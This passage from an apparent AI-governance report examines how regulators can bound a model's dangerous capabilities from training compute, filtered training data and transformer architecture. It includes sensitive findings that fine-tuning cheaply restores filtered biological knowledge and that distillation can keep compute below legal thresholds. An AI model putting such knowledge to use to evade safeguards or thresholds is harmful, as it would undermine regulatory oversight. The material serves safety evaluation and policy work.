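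Lourie and colleagues also re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study. On 18 of them (39 percent), performance improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell. On the other 28, it got worse, changed direction, jumped, or was too noisy to show a usable trend. The experimental setup also affected the results. One test of common sense showed a clean trend in one research group's models and an irregular one in another's, although both groups had used some of the same training data. These results come from only two projects, so 39 percent is not a general success rate for forecasts, but they mean that a developer has to demonstrate a trend for the specific skill being forecast.

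Forecasts work better under controlled conditions. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, predicted accuracy on 12 benchmarks directly from compute. For accuracy Q, they used the formula

−log Q = A / C^α,

with A and α fitted separately for each benchmark. For multiple-choice tests, they first adjusted the scores for guessing. They fitted the formula to training runs of up to 6 × 10^21 FLOP and then predicted the scores of models with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The average error was about 2 percentage points, and the largest, on school-level maths problems, was 5.6. According to Krajewski and colleagues, OpenAI had earlier forecast GPT-4's average performance on a coding benchmark from models with a thousandth of its compute, though results on individual problems did not always follow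 the average.

These are good forecasts, but they don't extend easily to Claim A. The fictitious model used 180 times as much compute as the largest run that Krajewski and colleagues fitted. For these forecasts, they also kept the training method fixed and used 20 tokens per parameter, while the fictitious model had 200. More seriously, they left out runs that scored less than 5 percentage points above chance, because such scores vary too much. A developer who wants to forecast a dangerous skill from small, safe models will often have only such scores, and will have no curve to extend if every small model fails the attack completely.

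A model's capability also depends on what data it was trained on. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), a review of what small models can reveal about large ones, reports that models trained on the same data tend to have the same capabilities when they have the same loss, even if they differ in size or architecture. *Capability Salience Vector* (2025) notes that the same compute can produce different performance when the data differ. For example, a developer could improve a model's cyberattack skills without changing its training compute by including more material on computer security. An argument from loss is therefore strongest within a series of models that one developer trained on the same data mixture.

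Ruan and colleagues (2024) proposed observational scaling laws, a method that avoids training such a series. They studied how performance varied with compute across existing models from many developers. Scores on many benchmarks tend to rise and fall together, so a few underlying factors can summarise them. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, found that three such factors explained about 95 percent of the variation in scores across their own collection of models. Only one factor rose clearly with compute. A skill that depended mainly on the other two could be strong in a model trained with little compute, so a developer would have to show that the skill in Claim A follows the factor that rises with compute.

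### Drawing an upper envelope

To verify that a model is below a threshold, a regulator needs to estimate the best result that a model with that much training compute could plausibly achieve, which may be much better than the expected result. One way is to give the same test to many models whose training compute is known and draw a curve, called the upper envelope, along the best results at each level of compute. If even the best models with similar compute fall far short of the threshold, the new model probably does too. The regulator still has to allow a margin in case the new model is better than any of those tested.

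Zhang and colleagues built such curves from about 5,000 existing test results and more than 2,000 models they evaluated themselves. They compared each model's score after all further training with the pre-training compute of its base model, then fitted an S-shaped curve to the 98th percentile of the scores. At 10^24 FLOP, close to the fictitious model's total, the curve reaches 83 percent on a test of following instructions, 54 percent on hard competition maths and 42 percent on graduate-level science questions.

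Zhang and colleagues tested whether the curves would last by fitting them to models from one period and checking them against models from the next. On four of six benchmarks, the share of new models below the curve stayed within 2 percentage points of the intended 98 percent. The curves also held up well against another set of models released up to March 2026. The main exception was maths, where scores kept rising above the old curve. The researchers could draw nearly the same curves for about a fifth of the evaluation cost by choosing carefully which models to test, so a regulator could afford to redraw them often.

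A regulator should not use such a curve as a ceiling without adjusting it, because about 2% of models score above it by design. Zhang and colleagues chose the 98th percentile to stop a few outliers from determining the result, which is sensible for planning a training budget. In a safety decision the outliers matter most, and someone needs to find out whether each one reflects an error or a better training method. The true limit could also be higher if the collection contains too few models of some unusually efficient type.

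GPT-5 shows how the method can go wrong. According to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI training compute, GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, an earlier OpenAI model. Yet GPT-5 was more capable overall. If a regulator had drawn the envelope before GPT-5 appeared, with GPT-4.5 as its highest point, the curve would have placed GPT-5 below GPT-4.5. Only a sufficient margin would have prevented the mistake. An envelope also needs accurate compute figures for the most capable models, but developers seldom publish them, and the figures used here are outside estimates.

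Zhang and colleagues found that base models already scored close to the envelope on broad knowledge tests, but that further training substantially raised scores on maths and following instructions. Total knowledge therefore seems to follow pre-training compute fairly closely, which supports Claim B a little. But a model with a low limit on a test of many subjects could still have detailed knowledge of one. To apply the envelope to Claim A, evaluators would first have to run a suitable attack test on many models of known compute, and the results would depend heavily on the agent software they used.

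### How a fixed ceiling ages

Researchers compare training runs from different years using effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for improvements in algorithms. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) uses an estimate by Ho and colleagues (2024) that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a run of 10^24 FLOP would be equivalent to a run of 3 × 10^24 FLOP a year earlier.

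The fictitious model's training compute is 9.3 times below 10^25 FLOP. If efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, a new model trained with that compute could match today's 10^25 FLOP models after log(9.3) / log(g) years. In the table, only the threefold rate comes from Ho and colleagues. The faster rates are assumptions that show how much the result depends on g.

| Efficiency gain per year | Time to cover a factor of 9.3 |
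|---|---|
| 3 times (Ho and colleagues) | 2.0 years |
| 6 times (assumed) | 1.2 years |
| 16 times (assumed) | 0.8 years |
| 60 times (assumed) | 0.5 years |

A single rate may not hold, because progress can come in jumps and its pace varies by skill. Ho and colleagues estimate that the invention of the transformer alone reduced the compute required by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to about two years of average progress. Zhang and colleagues estimated the best attainable scores for models with 13 billion parameters, less than half the size of the fictitious model. Between the earliest and latest models in their data, the attainable score rose from 3 to 94 percent on hard competition maths, but only from 15 to 52 percent on a broad knowledge test. Part of these gains probably comes from training small models on more text, which uses more compute, but that doesn't explain why maths improved so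 much more. The attack in Claim A requires a lot of reasoning, so a ceiling for it may become outdated sooner than one for general knowledge.

During Claim A's 12 months, better training methods matter only if someone uses them to retrain the finished model. But methods may also have improved between when evaluators drew the envelope and when the developer trained the new model. Suppose the envelope was a year old by then. Allowing 30 percent for error in the compute estimate and a factor of 3 for a year's gain in training efficiency, the regulator should read the curve at 1.08 × 10^24 × 1.3 × 3, or about 4.2 × 10^24 FLOP. The claim then requires that every model up to that level failed at the attack by a wide margin. If the annual gain were 16 times, the reading would be at 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP, above the EU's line, and the method could hardly distinguish the fictitious model from much larger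 ones.

A regulator can make a similar correction for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Most of the models Zhang and colleagues collected are open-weight, because outsiders can test them freely. If closed developers have better methods, an envelope made from open models will be too low for a closed one. Scher and colleagues suggest that if American companies paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and Chinese companies publish many of the strongest open-weight models. Six months corresponds to a factor of about 1.7 in compute if efficiency grows 3-fold a year, and a factor of 4 if it grows 16-fold. Some of the lag may come from a shortage of chips, which would make the correction smaller.

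Fixed compute thresholds in law become outdated in the same way, while the compute used for the most advanced models has doubled about every six months, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes that an expert panel revise the limits regularly and that regulators have the power to change them quickly. This would help with gradual progress, but a panel can react to a sudden improvement only after someone discovers it and the regulator learns of it.

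### Capability paid for in another run

A model can also benefit from compute not counted in its own training total. In distillation, a developer trains a smaller model to reproduce the outputs of a larger one. A developer can also have a strong model write synthetic data, such as worked solutions to problems, and add it to a new model's training text. In both cases, the new model learns from the results of a compute-intensive training run without repeating it.

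The European Commission counts only part of the compute behind synthetic data and distillation toward its 10^25 FLOP threshold. A provider must include the compute used to generate synthetic data that are not publicly accessible, including any samples it discarded. It can leave out the compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data, because these may be indistinguishable from other public text. It can also leave out the compute used to train the teacher model in distillation.

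Suppose 1 trillion of the fictitious model's 6 trillion tokens came from a teacher model with 400 billion parameters. Generating a token takes only a forward pass, with 2 operations per parameter, so the trillion tokens took 8 × 10^23 FLOP to generate. Whether this compute counts toward the fictitious model's total depends on how the developer obtained the text.

| Source of the trillion tokens | Compute added | Model's total |
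|---|---|---|
| The developer generated them privately and kept them all | 8 × 10^23 | 1.9 × 10^24 |
| The developer generated ten times as many privately and kept the best tenth | 8 × 10^24 | 9.1 × 10^24 |
| The developer downloaded a public dataset that someone else had generated | None | 1.1 × 10^24 |

If the downloaded text is identical to the text the developer would have generated and kept, the resulting models can be identical too, even though one has a much higher compute total. Training the teacher on 15 trillion tokens would have taken 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, 33 times as much as training the student, and none of the three totals includes that compute.

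The exclusions make sense for a legal category, because a developer often cannot know how much compute went into text it found on the internet, but they make the total less useful as evidence of a capability ceiling. An envelope that includes distilled models partly corrects for this, since their scores reflect what they learned from their teachers. But the envelope can't account for a better teacher that appeared later. For Claim A, the developer should disclose which models produced training data and whether any of them can carry out the attack. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that none of the existing compute rules includes an independent technical check on whether developers have used distillation or fine-tuning to get around the thresholds.

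### Pairing a compute cap with limits on research

If a ceiling becomes outdated because methods improve, one response is to restrict those improvements. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) propose this. MIRI is an American organisation that warns that AI far more capable than humans could cause human extinction. Under their draft agreement, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval from inspectors, who would examine the code and data beforehand and could order a pause if the model showed worrying abilities. The coalition would also ban more than 10^23 FLOP of further training on existing models.

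Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit capability directly, but they think nobody can confidently predict a model's capabilities before training it. They instead cap training compute slightly below that of models near the state of the art in August 2025, such as DeepSeek-V3, which used about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. They expect models below the cap to be safe with the algorithms of that time, and want to leave some room for algorithmic progress.

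The agreement would also restrict research that greatly reduces the compute needed for general-purpose AI, enables training outside monitored sites or makes AI chips more efficient. Training runs that require approval could use only techniques on an official list. Without these limits, the effective compute allowed under the cap would triple each year, by Ho and colleagues' estimate, and a breakthrough could undermine the cap with little warning.

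The fictitious model would be illegal under this agreement because its estimated compute is 8 percent above the cap. That excess is well within the 30 percent error that the European Commission tolerates. If the agreement tolerated the same error, inspectors could not tell from the estimate alone whether the developer had exceeded the cap. The further training that Claims A and B allow, 1 percent of the original compute, would be 1.08 × 10^22 FLOP and would itself need approval.

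The research limits are the most contentious part of the proposal. Scher and colleagues accept that banning research is normally a bad idea and that governments currently lack the political will for such an agreement. They estimate that thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills, and they would rely on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence services to detect violations. A regulator with no power over research has to put an expiry date on any compute ceiling instead.

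Other proposals set very different caps. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight plans for international agreements, only four of which specify compute limits. MIRI's plan would ban training above 10^24 FLOP, another would ban it above 10^25, and two would ban it above 10^27. Some of this thousandfold range reflects different aims and attitudes to risk, but it also suggests that there is no agreed amount of compute below which models are safe.

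### The dispute over compute thresholds

Some critics doubt that compute is a useful basis for regulation. The researcher Sara Hooker argues that the relationship between scale and capability is becoming less predictable, and that larger models aren't reliably better. Zhang and colleagues tested this on public benchmarks and found that small models had nearly caught up with larger ones in maths but still trailed them in broad knowledge.

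In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) objects that nearly every major AI regulation is based on the assumption that larger pre-training runs are the main source of new capabilities. He cites reports that leading companies were disappointed with their latest large runs, which some researchers blame on a limited supply of good text. But companies were still improving their models by other means, such as letting them reason longer before answering. If this continued, more companies could build highly capable models, including some that regulators were not watching. Caputo acknowledges that experts disagree about whether pre-training has reached its limits.

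His objection is strongest against rules that count only pre-training. The EU's total includes later training, so a company that uses a lot of compute to teach a model to reason still has to count it. But no total of training compute includes the compute used when the model runs, and *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that none of the existing threshold rules it reviews imposes a duty based on that compute.

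Defenders reply that the alternatives are harder to apply. A compute threshold works before a model exists, and according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), it spares smaller developers because only a few companies can afford the largest training runs. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that most risks increase gradually while thresholds are all-or-nothing, so any threshold is a compromise between what deserves scrutiny and what regulators can measure. *Beyond Training* also accepts compute as a useful first screen for potentially powerful models.

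These replies justify using compute to decide which models to examine first, but they do not show that the remaining models are harmless. According to *Small models, big threats* (2026), current compute controls still leave people with enough compute for several kinds of harmful campaign. Lowering the limits enough to prevent these campaigns would also disrupt ordinary work such as predicting protein structures, transcribing customer calls and filtering spam. A regulator could reasonably give the fictitious model a lighter initial review because of its low compute. But to accept Claim A, the regulator would also need evidence that models with several times as much effective compute fail at the attack.

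## Bounding capability from what the training data leaves out

For Claim B, about specialist biological knowledge, the developer can argue from the training data rather than from training compute, because compute does not determine which subjects a model learns about. A model cannot recall an arbitrary fact that was not in its training data, so a record that the developer removed every document containing the listed facts before training supports an upper limit on the model's biological knowledge.

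The argument assumes that the filter caught the relevant material, that the model cannot work out the missing facts from the remaining text, and that nobody supplies them later through further training or in a prompt. The developer must also use its training records to prove that the data it listed are the data it used.

### Deep Ignorance

The main public test is *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), from AISI and EleutherAI, a non-profit research group. The researchers trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, using unfiltered data for one and filtered data for the others. As a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, they filtered out text on the topics of WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test of harmless facts closely related to dangerous ones.

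The filter first searched the training data for terms from a blocklist that a language model had compiled from about 24,000 relevant documents. About 92 percent of the training documents contained too few of these terms to be flagged for review. The strict version of the filter discarded every flagged document, which removed 8.4 percent of documents in the main training phase and 9.4 percent in a shorter final phase on higher-quality text. A more selective version used a classifier, a small model trained on labelled examples, to review the flagged documents in the final phase, and removed 5.0 percent of them. Even with the classifier, filtering used less than 1 percent of the training compute.

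Scores on WMDP-Bio can overstate what a model knows, because always choosing the longest answer gets 46 percent right, compared with 25 percent for random guessing. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and also used a second format in which the model never sees the options side by side. The filtered models scored near chance in the second format and below the unfiltered model on the multiple-choice questions. The researchers saw no loss on tests of common sense, reading comprehension and knowledge outside biology.

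The filtered models resisted attempts to restore the knowledge with up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text. This was more than ten times as much fine-tuning as models protected by methods applied after training could resist. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopaedia articles restored none of it. Claim B allows further training only on data without the listed knowledge, so the encyclopaedia result matches its conditions more closely.

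The resistance is strong compared with the alternatives but small in absolute terms, since 305 million tokens is about 0.06 percent of the model's original training data. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that the computing for one such fine-tuning run costs about $50, provided that the attacker already has suitable text. O'Brien and colleagues expect the text to be harder to obtain than the computing, and note that the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make.

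Filtering also did not stop the models from using information in their prompts. The researchers produced 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. Circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's internal processing of a topic, prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and supplied text together. This result does not refute Claim B, which excludes outside documents and so covers only what the model remembers.

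### Later experiments and a dispute

Anthropic ran a similar experiment on text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) reports that filtering lowered accuracy on harmful questions from 33.7 to 30.8 percent, where guessing gives 25, without significantly reducing general abilities. The paper calls this a one-third reduction because the unfiltered model scored only 8.7 points above chance and filtering removed 2.9 of them. The unfiltered model had little of this knowledge, and the filtered model kept about two thirds of it, so the result would not support a claim that the knowledge is absent.

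Two papers from 2026 found that filtering training data has a larger effect on larger models. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject and trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. At the largest size, a model trained with whole documents removed predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about a thirtieth of the compute. Removing individual tokens instead reduced that fraction to less than a seven-thousandth. Both compute gaps widened with model size. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, found the same widening gap between filtered and unfiltered models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters.

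Measuring the effect this way is useful to a regulator because it turns an argument about training data into a comparison with unfiltered models trained with less compute. If the thirtyfold figure held for the fictitious model, that model would perform about as well on the listed biology as an unfiltered model trained with 3.6 × 10^22 FLOP, and evaluators could give the closed list to models of that kind. But the figure comes from much smaller models and a much broader subject, so the developer would have to measure the effect for its own model.

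The resistance to fine-tuning is in dispute. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, argue that a model that lacks information at release may still relearn it quickly, and that filtering may explain little of the resistance O'Brien and colleagues measured. If they are right, the filtered models still lack the knowledge when released, but a regulator should not count on that lasting once somebody has the relevant text. O'Brien himself, in a post on the forum LessWrong, worries that companies treat filtering as a robust solution for open-weight models. He expects aggressive filtering to work for a time and then fail as models improve.

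### Models of DNA and proteins

Developers of models that learn from biological sequences instead of ordinary text already rely on excluding some training data. The training data for Evo 2, a genome model, omits the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants. The data for ESM3-open, a protein model, omits a large set of viral proteins. The model's developers found that it became substantially worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins but hardly worse for other proteins.

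Later studies tested whether the effects of such exclusions last. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) tested a 7-billion-parameter version of Evo 2 before and after fine-tuning, examining both its internal values and its outputs, and inferred that relevant knowledge persists despite the filtering. Another team improved some of Evo 2's dual-use abilities by fine-tuning it on excluded genomes. But as Maiwald and colleagues point out, nobody has an unfiltered Evo 2 to compare it with, so these results can't show how much the exclusion originally removed.

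Maiwald and colleagues therefore trained their own filtered and unfiltered protein models, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. Filtering out viral proteins lowered performance on those proteins, especially in larger models, and barely changed performance on others. Fine-tuning on the excluded sequences then restored nearly all of the lost performance. In the most expensive case, this took at most 2.4 × 10^19 FLOP, or less than $80 of computing time. By the 6 × N × D formula, that is about 0.4 percent of the compute used to train the model. Claim B allows 1 percent, so a similar claim about this protein model would fail unless it also restricted the data.

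Restricting the training data may not be enough to limit every ability. When Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned their largest filtered model only on measurements from non-viral proteins, its average score on viral ones rose from 0.141 to 0.214. That closed 63 percent of the original gap to the unfiltered model, and 33 percent on a separate set of tests. The unfiltered model also gained from the same training, so a gap remained. Predicting mutation effects is partly a general skill that carries over from one group of proteins to another, while an isolated fact from Claim B's list should carry over less. The researchers trained each model only once, and stress that their tests measure performance on viral proteins, not the ability to cause harm.

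### What a filter misses

Suppose one in a million of the fictitious model's 6 trillion training tokens is relevant to Claim B. A filter that misses 1 percent of these 6 million relevant tokens leaves 60,000 of them in the training data. If a document averages 1,000 tokens, this is about 60 documents among 6 billion.

A stricter filter setting would catch more of the relevant text but also discard more harmless text. If the filter wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless tokens, it discards 60 billion, or about 10,000 for every relevant token it removes. O'Brien and colleagues deliberately removed too much, and at their rate of 8.4 percent the fictitious developer would lose about 500 billion tokens and have to find replacements or repeat other text. The developer therefore has a commercial reason to choose a lenient setting, so a regulator should ask which setting it used.

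An auditor can estimate the filter's miss rate by running it on documents already known to be relevant. If it catches all 300 out of 300, its miss rate for documents of that kind is below 1 percent at 95 percent confidence. Confirming a 1 percent miss rate by reading a random sample of the retained data is impractical, because the auditor would have to read about 300 million documents to have a 95 percent chance of finding even one of the 60 documents.

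The result depends on choosing realistic documents. Chen and colleagues had no labelled examples, so they compared their classifiers on documents written by a language model. The top classifier scored 0.96 out of 1 on a measure that combines misses and false alarms. But when they added it to their working filter, the resulting model scored slightly higher on harmful questions than it would have with no filter. They suspect that real training documents differ too much from the artificial ones. An auditor's test set should therefore consist of real documents, including awkward ones such as translations, poor scans and forum posts that use informal names.

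Labels are imperfect even in a well-studied subject. Rathi and Radford's best token classifier for medicine disagreed with their reference labels 11 percent of the time, and the reference labels also contained mistakes. If the fictitious developer's filter missed 11 percent of the relevant text, 660,000 tokens would get through.

### How little is enough

No study has established how much leftover text is safe. That partly depends on how the text is distributed. A model is more likely to learn one fact repeated across sixty documents than any of sixty facts that are each mentioned once, in a different document.

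Some evidence suggests that a model can learn a capability from a small amount of text. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, picked up some basic French from short phrases that occasionally appeared in its English training documents. Rathi and Radford deliberately added errors to the labels they used for filtering. When the error rate was low, a small increase made filtering much less effective, but further increases mattered less and less.

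Some text also contributes far more to a capability than average text does. *Bergson* (2026) fine-tuned a filtered *Deep Ignorance* model on 130 million mostly relevant tokens and estimated how much each token contributed to the model's score on a biosecurity test. Repeating the training without the most influential tenth of the tokens raised the model's loss on the test 21 times as much as removing a random tenth. A filter with a low average miss rate could therefore still fail badly by letting through one good review article.

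Fine-tuning experiments don't establish how much relevant text a model needs to learn the capability either, because they present that text all at once, while the 60,000 leftover tokens in the example are scattered through 6 trillion others. They show that the amount depends on how the developer trained the model as well as on the filter. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered medicine out of the training data and also suppressed medical knowledge during pre-training, for instance by training the model to predict medical text badly. They compared the resulting model with one protected by filtering alone. At 1 billion parameters, it needed more than 20 times as many tokens of medical papers to catch up with an unfiltered model.

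Filtering could become more or less effective as models grow. In experiments so far it has become more effective, but Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse if very capable models learn from the few samples the filter misses. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026), which studies filtering for quality, not safety, finds that sufficiently large models extract useful information even from very noisy data. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists whether larger models need more extensive filtering as an open question. The fictitious model has more than four times the parameters of the *Deep Ignorance* models and about eleven times the training tokens, so their results can't establish how well filtering would work at its scale.

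The developer could measure the effect in its own model by inventing some harmless facts before training and inserting some once, some ten times and some a hundred times into the data. Testing the finished model on them would show roughly how many mentions it needs to remember a fact. The developer could then estimate the risk from 60 missed documents, at least for facts about as hard to learn as the invented ones.

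Developers can also handle imperfect labels by confining the knowledge to a part of the model that they can delete. In the method of Roland and colleagues, text on a sensitive subject mainly updates a separate group of parameters, which the developer removes after training. When only some of the sensitive text was labelled, this removed the knowledge far better than filtering did. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) reports a similar advantage for a related method when labels contain errors. But the model is still trained on the sensitive text, so the developer has to show that the deletion worked and can no longer argue that the text was left out of training.

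### Knowledge-bound and skill-bound thresholds

Claim B concerns a knowledge-bound threshold, which a model stays below mainly because it lacks particular facts. Claim A concerns a skill-bound threshold, which a model reaches by becoming good enough at using widely available knowledge. Data exclusions are much better evidence for claims like B than for claims like A.

Filtering worked on the specialist biology studied by O'Brien and colleagues, but earlier experiments with filtering toxic text had not made models reliably safer. O'Brien and colleagues hypothesize that precise scientific knowledge comes from a small set of documents, which a developer can remove, and that a model can pick up a general tendency such as rudeness from almost anywhere because it needs no precise knowledge.

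Breaking into a network also draws on skills taught by many ordinary sources. Public code, software manuals and help forums teach a model to write programs, interpret error messages, understand how administrators configure computers and change its plan when something fails. A developer could delete every published account of an attack and leave most of the skill intact, while deleting the programming material would make the model useless to many customers. The developer may also strengthen the skill through reinforcement learning on harmless programming tasks, where there is no suspicious document to remove. Claim A allows tools and further training on any public data, so an attacker could put the deleted accounts back.

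Research on removing cyber knowledge has not yet tested this kind of skill. Roland and colleagues used research papers as their cybersecurity material and measured how well the model predicted such papers, not whether it could carry out attacks. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, which describes the same work, acknowledges that some dual-use abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate. For Claim A, a data list can at most show that the developer did not train the model specifically on attack exercises, which gives the regulator one less reason to expect the model to outperform others with similar compute.

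The boundary is less clear in biology than Claim B suggests. A model might infer a missing fact from related ones, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* asks whether dangerous abilities can emerge from data that a filter has approved. Claim B allows for some inference because it compares the model with biology graduates, who can also infer some of the answers. But a model that reasons much better than a graduate could exceed that standard without having seen any of the listed facts. Data exclusions therefore need to be supplemented with a test of reasoning in related, harmless areas.

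### Controls on biological data

Excluding data from training achieves little if anyone can download the same data and fine-tune the model on it. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026) therefore proposes controlling biological data more strictly the more dangerous it could be.

The protein experiments give this idea some support. When Maiwald and colleagues excluded only some groups of viruses, performance fell mainly on those groups, and the models did not easily make up the loss from data on others. Controls on a small, well-chosen set could limit what models learn while leaving researchers the rest of the data. Broader exclusions brought diminishing returns. At 650 million parameters, removing 42 times as many entries increased the effect only about 1.6 times.

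Most of the relevant protein data is already public. Controls can keep new data out of circulation but can't recall existing copies. For Claim B, a regulator should ask whether the listed knowledge is already in open databases or journals. If it is, attackers may train the model on it, and the claim doesn't cover a model trained that way.

### What to ask about a data list

O'Brien and colleagues found that several developers had publicly mentioned removing harmful content from pre-training data, but that none had given precise details of what they removed, how they found it, how much there was or how they checked the result. Fortune (2025) quotes OpenAI's statement that it filtered its open-weight model's data for hazardous biosecurity knowledge. In the same article, Stella Biderman, who co-wrote *Deep Ignorance*, calls the large companies "incredibly secretive" about pre-training.

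"Safety filtering" can also refer to filtering that is unrelated to Claim B. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes filtering a model's pre-training data to reduce safety risks, but it names only personal data and sexual or otherwise unsuitable content. It leaves targeted detection of individual harms to future work. A regulator who accepted "the developer filtered the data for safety" as support for Claim B could be relying on a filter that did not target biology.

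An auditor should therefore start from the closed list and check the training data against it. For each listed fact, the developer should identify known documents that contain it and show whether the filter removed them. The auditor should also search the retained data independently for the same facts in different wording and other languages, and test the filter on documents the developer has not seen.

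The list of training data has to cover every stage of training, including the final phase of pre-training, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. If the developer started from an existing model's parameters, that model's training data belong on the list too. Text generated by other models needs particular attention. If a teacher model that could state the excluded facts generated a trillion of the 6 trillion tokens, its text could have reintroduced those facts in words that a keyword search would miss. The auditor should ask which of the facts the teacher could state and whether the developer filtered its output.

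The record of removed documents needs protection because someone could use it to train the knowledge back in. O'Brien and colleagues withheld their filtered-out data as a precaution, even though it concerned only a harmless stand-in. For real hazards, the auditor should examine the removed documents on the developer's premises without taking a copy.

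## Bounding capability from the model's architecture

A model's architecture is the arrangement of operations that turns its input into output, including the number of layers and how they connect. Training changes the parameters but normally leaves the architecture alone. If a developer could prove that no model with a given architecture can do a task, the proof would cover every prompt and every fine-tuned version, which testing cannot do. Theorists have proved limits of this kind for transformers, but most of these limits no longer hold once the model can write out intermediate steps.

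### What a transformer can compute in one pass

To produce one token, the fictitious model passes all the text so far through its 60 layers. Each layer does many calculations in parallel, but it can't start until the layer before it has finished. A longer text adds calculations within each layer but doesn't add layers.

Theorists compare such a pass with a circuit of gates, each of which reads yes-or-no values and outputs one. The class TC0 contains the problems that these circuits can solve with a fixed number of layers, however long the input is. Each gate can reverse a value or check whether all, any or most of its inputs are yes, and the number of gates can grow no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) build on their earlier proof that a transformer with a fixed number of layers and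 limited numerical precision can solve only TC0 problems in one pass.

Suppose the input describes a computer network as a list of one-way connections between machines. Checking whether more than half of the machines run outdated software is a TC0 problem, because a single gate can check for a majority. Checking whether any route leads from one machine to another is probably not a TC0 problem, because routes get longer as the network grows while the number of layers stays the same. This second claim depends on conjectures that most complexity theorists believe but nobody has proved. *Let Me Think!* (2025) also uses the route problem to illustrate the limit.

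These theorems describe what happens as inputs grow without limit. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) notes that real models have a fixed maximum input, such as 256,000 tokens. When input size is capped, even a very shallow circuit can solve any problem if it is large enough to store all the answers. The theorems therefore can't prove that a particular model will fail on a particular network of 50 machines. A problem outside TC0 may also be easy in most cases, because the theorem only requires every TC0 circuit to fail on some inputs.

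### What writing out steps adds

A reasoning model writes text, called its chain of thought, before its answer. Each token it writes goes back in as input, so the model gets another pass through its layers with a new intermediate result to work from. Merrill and Sabharwal worked out how the benefit depends on how fast the number of written tokens grows with the length of the input.

If the number of tokens grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, the model gains little and still cannot solve the route problem, assuming the same kind of conjecture. If it grows in proportion to the length, the model can simulate any finite-state machine, a device that reads symbols in order and tracks which of a fixed set of states it is in. If it grows with the square of the length, the model can solve the route problem. If it can grow as any power of the length, the model can solve exactly the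 problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, which include those solved by most algorithms people use in practice. The results about what the model can solve assume a slightly modified transformer, and Merrill and Sabharwal expect that running a large model for that many passes would usually be impractical. Still, a theorem that places every polynomial-time problem within the model's reach gives a regulator no reason to think that a network attack is impossible.

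He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, measured how much writing out intermediate steps helps a model. Their main task amounts to tracking a solid object with 60 possible orientations through a series of turns. Small transformers that wrote down the orientation after every turn solved sequences of up to 128 turns. When the researchers replaced this text with filler, random tokens or a template, accuracy fell to between 1.5 and 1.9 percent, about the same as guessing. Models trained to answer without writing could track about 8 turns with 2 layers, 30 turns with 4 layers and 110 turns with 8 layers.

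He and colleagues call the best accuracy that any circuit of fixed depth can reach on a task its "ceiling". Earlier mathematical work implies that the ceiling for the turning problem is no better than guessing once sequences are long enough, but this result too depends on an unproved conjecture about what fixed-depth circuits can do. The ceiling for ordinary maths benchmarks is unknown, so researchers can only measure how accuracy changes when they remove the written reasoning. Removing it lowered the accuracy of the open-weight models in this study by between 52 and 82 percentage points.

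### A ceiling for the fictitious model

Suppose the developer limits each run of the fictitious model to 4,000 generated tokens. A result can pass up through 60 layers, come out as a token and re-enter at the bottom, so the longest possible sequence of layer steps is

60 × 4,000 = 240,000.

Prompt length doesn't change this, because the model processes the prompt's tokens in parallel. A developer might argue that a 20-hour attack needs more than 240,000 sequential steps, and that Claim A is therefore true by arithmetic.

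The argument must first account for the fact that one layer can handle several steps of reasoning. In the experiment by He and colleagues, a model used 8 layers to follow about 110 turns, or roughly 14 per layer. A model can do this by combining neighbouring turns in pairs, then combining the results in pairs, and so on. Some tasks that look sequential to a person therefore need far fewer layers than steps.

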